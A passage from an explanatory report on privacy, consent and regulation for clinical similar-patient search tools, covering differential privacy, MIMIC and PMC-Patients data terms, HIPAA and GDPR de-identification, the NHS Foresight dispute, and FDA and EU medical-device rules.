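| 1,000 | 400 | 0.14 percentage points |
| 50 | 20 | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 2 | 28 points |

The noise hardly affects the result for the large group but makes the result for five patients useless. Each additional question also weakens the protection, because the values of ε add up. Ten questions at ε = 1 give a total ε of 10, which corresponds to a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The system therefore has to limit the number of questions or add more noise to each answer.

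The same thing happens when a model learns from patient records. A differentially private training method limits how much each patient can change the model's parameters, then adds noise. The noise hides a pattern found in five patients but not one shared by 10,000. Any differentially private method has this effect, because it follows from the definition. With ε = 0.1, removing all five patients could change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or 1.65, so the model can't have learned much from them. Nemecek and colleagues propose differentially private training as a defence for clinical models, but it would make the models less useful for rare diseases, where doctors most need help.

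A search that shows individual patients' records cannot satisfy the definition of differential privacy. If a patient is not in the collection, the probability that the search shows their record is zero. If the patient is in the collection, the formula limits that probability to e^ε × 0, which is also zero. A looser version of differential privacy allows a tiny extra probability, but a useful search has to show the closest patient almost every time. Hospitals can apply differential privacy to statistics and trained models. If they want doctors to read about real patients, they have to decide who may see those cases and what readers may do with them.

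## Consent, data agreements and law

Patients in case reports usually signed a form that let doctors publish their story. But for MIMIC, the Boston hospital's ethics board waived individual consent for a project that used de-identified records and did not affect care.

### What patients in case reports agreed to

Most medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Under these, authors should leave out names, initials and other identifying details unless the science requires them. If readers could still recognise the patient, the authors need written consent, have to show the patient the manuscript, and should explain that the article may appear online. Some journals, such as the *Journal of Medical Case Reports*, require written consent for every case. The *BMJ*'s consent form states that nobody can guarantee complete anonymity, and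 that patients can't withdraw consent once the journal has committed the article to publication.

Consent is therefore usual in PMC-Patients but not universal. A journal that considers a report anonymous may not ask for consent, and Zhao and colleagues also took patients from articles that aren't labelled as case reports. The consent statement is normally at the end of an article, outside the section their program copies, so users of the dataset have to open the original article to check for one.

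The people who wrote these forms had human readers in mind, and there are two views on whether the consent also covers programs. One is that it does, because patients agreed to let anyone read their story, often in the hope of helping others, and a search merely brings it to a doctor who needs it. The other is that consent covers only what a patient could have expected when signing. Someone who agreed in 2009 to an article in a specialist journal probably pictured a few hundred doctors reading it, and could not have foreseen a program that identifies the patient by comparing the article with news stories. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of *contextual integrity* supports the second view. It holds that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and that moving it elsewhere can wrong them even if it was never secret.

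The second view is more persuasive for some uses than for others. A doctor who finds a case report through a search and reads it to help another patient is using the report as intended. Bulk extraction creates copies, so if a journal retracts a report because the patient never consented, the summary stays in every downloaded copy until someone deletes it. In PMC-Patients, the summary can be found and deleted because its identifier contains the article's number. A model trained on the summary has no such entry to delete, so training is the hardest use to justify by a consent form that doesn't mention training.

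Authors or publishers grant open licences, but they can't give away rights that belong to the patient. The terms of Creative Commons licences exclude privacy rights. The licence on PMC-Patients therefore determines whether researchers may copy, adapt and share the text, but not whether the patient consented or whether European law treats the summary as personal data. Its "non-commercial" condition excludes uses aimed primarily at commercial advantage. A university experiment qualifies and a company selling the search to hospitals does not, but a private hospital that uses it for paying patients is hard to classify.

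### Records under a signed agreement

MIMIC's distributors rely on a contract. According to the MIMIC documentation, researchers must take a course on research with human subjects, become credentialed users of PhysioNet (the website that distributes the data), and sign a data use agreement. PhysioNet's licence forbids them to share access and allows them to use the data only for lawful scientific research. If they find details that might identify a patient or an institution, they must promptly report where those details appear.

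These clauses rule out most clinical uses. A hospital that showed MIMIC patients' records as matches during ordinary care would be using those records for treatment, and every doctor who opened one would need their own credentials.

Sending a record to an outside language model also counts as sharing it. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) ruled out OpenAI's own services but suggested using Microsoft's Azure version with human review of the data switched off. The current rules, in PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), strongly recommend models that run on the researchers' own computers and endorse no outside service. Researchers who use one anyway have to make sure that the provider doesn't keep the data, train on them or let employees read them. PhysioNet warns that services advertised as having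 "zero data retention" may still keep logs or temporary copies. The notice also repeats that the agreement prohibits sending data through a company's programming interface but then sets conditions for doing so, so only a local model clearly satisfies both parts.

Under PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), researchers should treat derived datasets and models as sensitive and share them only on PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the source data. MED-COPILOT's program rewrites MIMIC records as SOAP notes, which are still subject to these terms. An index of embeddings presumably is too.

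A public demonstration built on MIMIC can be permissible, since some demonstrations expose no records. Examples are a video with an invented patient and a website that searches only the simulated half of MED-COPILOT's cases. A website that lets any visitor open the matching MIMIC notes does expose records, even if the notes contain no names. A page that shows only the model's answer is harder to judge. It could still breach the data use agreement if the answer repeats passages from the notes, or if the program sends the notes to a company that stores them. Anyone assessing a demonstration should check what the retrieved cases contain, what visitors can download and where the language model runs. MED-COPILOT used MIMIC records and tested an OpenAI model, which is a reason to ask about storage settings but is not evidence of a breach.

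### One summary under different legal tests

The US health privacy rule, HIPAA, offers two ways to de-identify a record. A hospital can remove 18 listed types of identifier, as long as it doesn't know that the remaining details could identify the patient. Alternatively, a qualified expert can determine that the risk of identification is "very small" and document the reasons. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has no list of identifiers to remove, a record is anonymous only if no one could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, considering the cost, time and available technology.

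An invented patient summary might read, "A 43-year-old ferry captain from a town of 9,000 people came to hospital on 12 March 2024 with bone pain. A biopsy showed Erdheim–Chester disease." This disease is a very rare disorder of immune cells.

| Detail | HIPAA's list | HIPAA's expert | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town of 9,000 | Remove | Might allow a larger region | Strong clue |
| 12 March 2024 | Keep only the year | Might allow a shifted date | Useful to someone who knows when he fell ill |
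| Aged 43 | Keep | Might prefer "in his forties" | Weak clue on its own |
| Ferry captain | Not listed | Would probably want a broader category | Strong clue, especially with the town |
| Erdheim–Chester disease | Keep | Depends on how many people in the area have it | Strong clue if anyone has mentioned it publicly |

After the listed identifiers are removed, the summary still describes a 43-year-old ferry captain who went to hospital in 2024 with a very rare disease, and his colleagues would recognise him. The hospital must also remove anything else it knows to be identifying. Official US guidance gives the example of a patient whose occupation is "former president of the State University". A careful hospital would likewise remove the ferry captain's occupation, but a program that only looks for the listed identifiers would leave it in. Under the GDPR, the shortened summary would probably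 still be personal data, since searching the web for ferry captains takes almost no effort.

The two laws also apply to different people. HIPAA binds health care providers, insurers and their contractors. It restricts what a US doctor may publish, but not what a researcher does with the article afterwards. The GDPR can apply to that researcher, because personal data remain protected after publication. It allows the research if there is a legal basis and a further justification for using health data, such as explicit consent or research with suitable safeguards. The GDPR doesn't protect people who have died, whereas HIPAA protects their records for 50 years after death.

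In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the same coded data can be personal for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each has a reasonable way of identifying the people in it. A hospital that holds the key to its patient codes must therefore treat the notes as personal data, while a researcher without the key may not have to. As language models get better at identifying patients from details in their notes, more notes will become personal data for researchers too.

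### The European Health Data Space

A newer EU law, the European Health Data Space regulation, creates a common procedure for using health records for purposes other than the patient's own care. It came into force on 26 March 2025. Its rules on this *secondary use* will apply to most types of data from 26 March 2029, and to some others, including genetic and clinical trial data, from 26 March 2031.

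Researchers and companies will apply to a national body for a permit, and hospitals will have to supply the data. The permitted purposes include research, training algorithms, and using other people's health data to improve treatment, which comes close to describing a similar-patient tool. Users will receive anonymised data unless they can show they need *pseudonymised* data, in which codes replace names. They will work in a secure environment, may not try to identify anyone, and may take out only results that contain no personal data. Patients can opt out without giving a reason, although countries may make exceptions for certain public purposes.

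These rules suit a tool like Best Care Choices, which shows doctors only group results. They are a poor fit for a search that shows individual histories, because each history would have to be anonymous before it left the secure environment, which is hardest to achieve for patients with rare diseases.

### The dispute over Foresight

NHS England, which oversees the country's public health service, already runs a secure environment for health records. Researchers from University College London and King's College London used it to train Foresight, a model that predicts the next event in a patient's history much as Epic's Comet does. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data came from about 57 million people and contained more than 10 billion events, such as diagnoses and hospital admissions, from November 2018 to December 2023.

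Some of the data came from general practitioners (GPs), whose records NHS England had collected during the pandemic for COVID-19 purposes only. NHS England had approved a broad research programme on COVID-19 and other conditions, without naming Foresight. A group representing GPs discussed that programme in June 2020 and July 2021. Foresight began only in 2023, according to medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the UK's data protection regulator by a medical privacy campaign group. The complaint describes how a board at the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), approved individual projects within the programme.

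The team announced Foresight in May 2025, and within a month the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) objected. Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that David Wrigley of the BMA said GPs had not known that data collected for COVID-19 research was training an AI model. The committee asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the regulator. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the RCGP, said in a statement (RCGP, 2025) that patients need to trust that nobody uses their data beyond what they have permitted.

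NHS England paused Foresight while its data protection officer reviewed the case. *AGD minutes 5th June 2025* (2025), from NHS England's advisory group on data, also reports that the research programme could start no new projects. The group then examined the last eight projects waiting. It supported four, according to NHS England's record of the 12 June meeting, *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025). Most members did not support the other four, because COVID-19 was not central enough or the purpose was too broad. The minutes therefore show an even split, although medConfidential's complaint says that the group rejected a majority.

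In its defence, NHS England points out that only approved researchers could see the data, that neither the data nor the model left the secure environment, and that the companies supplying the computers had no access to either. It told Digital Health News that the GPs' advisory group had reviewed the data sharing agreement. Using everyone's records also has a medical justification, because smaller datasets often contain too few people from minority groups or with rare diseases.

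Critics reply that secure storage does not make an unapproved purpose acceptable. medConfidential also disputes the claim that the researchers had removed personal information. The records carried codes instead of names, but events kept their dates and remained linked. A woman who has given birth three times is almost certainly the only person with those three dates, and anyone who knows them could find the rest of her history. Fewer women would have three births within Foresight's five years of data, but other series of dated events can be just as distinctive. However, only someone working inside the secure environment could exploit this, and none of these documents reports that anyone identified a patient.

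The main disagreement is therefore about whether Foresight was a COVID-19 project. Digital Health News' *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025) described it in May as limited to COVID-19 research. The announcement also mentioned predicting heart attacks and new diagnoses, and NHS England's page lists uses beyond COVID-19 as a future aim. A model trained on whole medical histories can serve either purpose, so the approval had to depend on what the team intended to do with it. The advisory group applied that test to eight related projects, and four failed. The group never assessed Foresight, so nobody knows whether it would have passed.

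The main source for the regulator's view is an opponent's account, medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*. It reports that the regulator treated NHS England, not HDR UK, as responsible for the data, and accepted NHS England's position that this was a COVID-19 project. The investigation report does not seem to be public, and ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) shows that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England when someone requested it.

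In February 2026 the government changed the rules for the pandemic GP data. *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (Gray, 2026) explains that approved studies may now use the data for other health research, but only for participants who gave explicit consent, or who lack the capacity to consent and whom the law allows the study to include. Three large studies whose volunteers had agreed to share their health data were seeking approval. The change doesn't help Foresight, which used the records of nearly the whole population without asking each person for consent.

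According to a passage medConfidential quotes from the Foresight team's August 2026 preprint, the team had trained several versions of the model, including one on all the data, and measured their accuracy before the pause, but had not asked to export the results. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) adds that the team has not submitted the project for approval. The project remains paused.

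### When a search becomes a medical device

Even with lawful data, a tool may need approval as a medical device. In the United States, some decision support software is exempt under a 2016 law. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) summarises the conditions, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) introduces the regulator's current guidance, which replaced the 2022 version on 6 January 2026. The software must meet four criteria:

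1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or published studies.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

The first criterion excludes the image search tools that radiologists tested on CT scans, and the third excludes tools for patients. The fourth matters most for text searches. According to the National Law Review, the software should describe its inputs, methods, data sources, testing and limitations in plain language, along with the relevant details about the patient.

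A search of published cases is likely to meet this condition, because the doctor can read every case it returns. A language model that suggests a diagnosis and links to similar cases can also meet it if the suggestion is actually based on those cases. Comet is less likely to meet it, because a doctor can't trace its predictions to the patients behind them. How the FDA would classify any of these tools depends on the tool's intended use and what its maker claims about it.

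However, the fourth criterion has a gap because a doctor can review everything a recommendation is based on without learning what the search missed, as in the pneumonia example.

The 2026 revision also relaxed the rules for software that gives a single recommendation instead of several options. In a webinar, the FDA said it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software otherwise meets the criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance doesn't define that phrase. This could matter when a search's closest matches all have the same diagnosis, because the developer might conclude that only one answer is appropriate when a specialist would recognize that the collection is biased. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*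 (2026) points out that the FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment. It also notes that the revision doesn't specifically mention AI, although the agency's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

In the EU, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually counts as a medical device, even if a doctor can review its reasoning, and most such software needs an assessment by an independent body. If it also uses AI, the AI Act generally classifies it as high-risk. Its maker must then manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep records of how the system operates, and design it so that people can oversee it. For a similar-patient search, checking data quality would mean examining which patients are missing, such as those whose treatment failed and whose doctors never wrote up the case.

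The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the AI Act itself lists as high-risk, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Until then, a similar-patient tool that counts as a device still has to meet the EU's existing rules for medical devices, and the GDPR applies to any personal data it uses.
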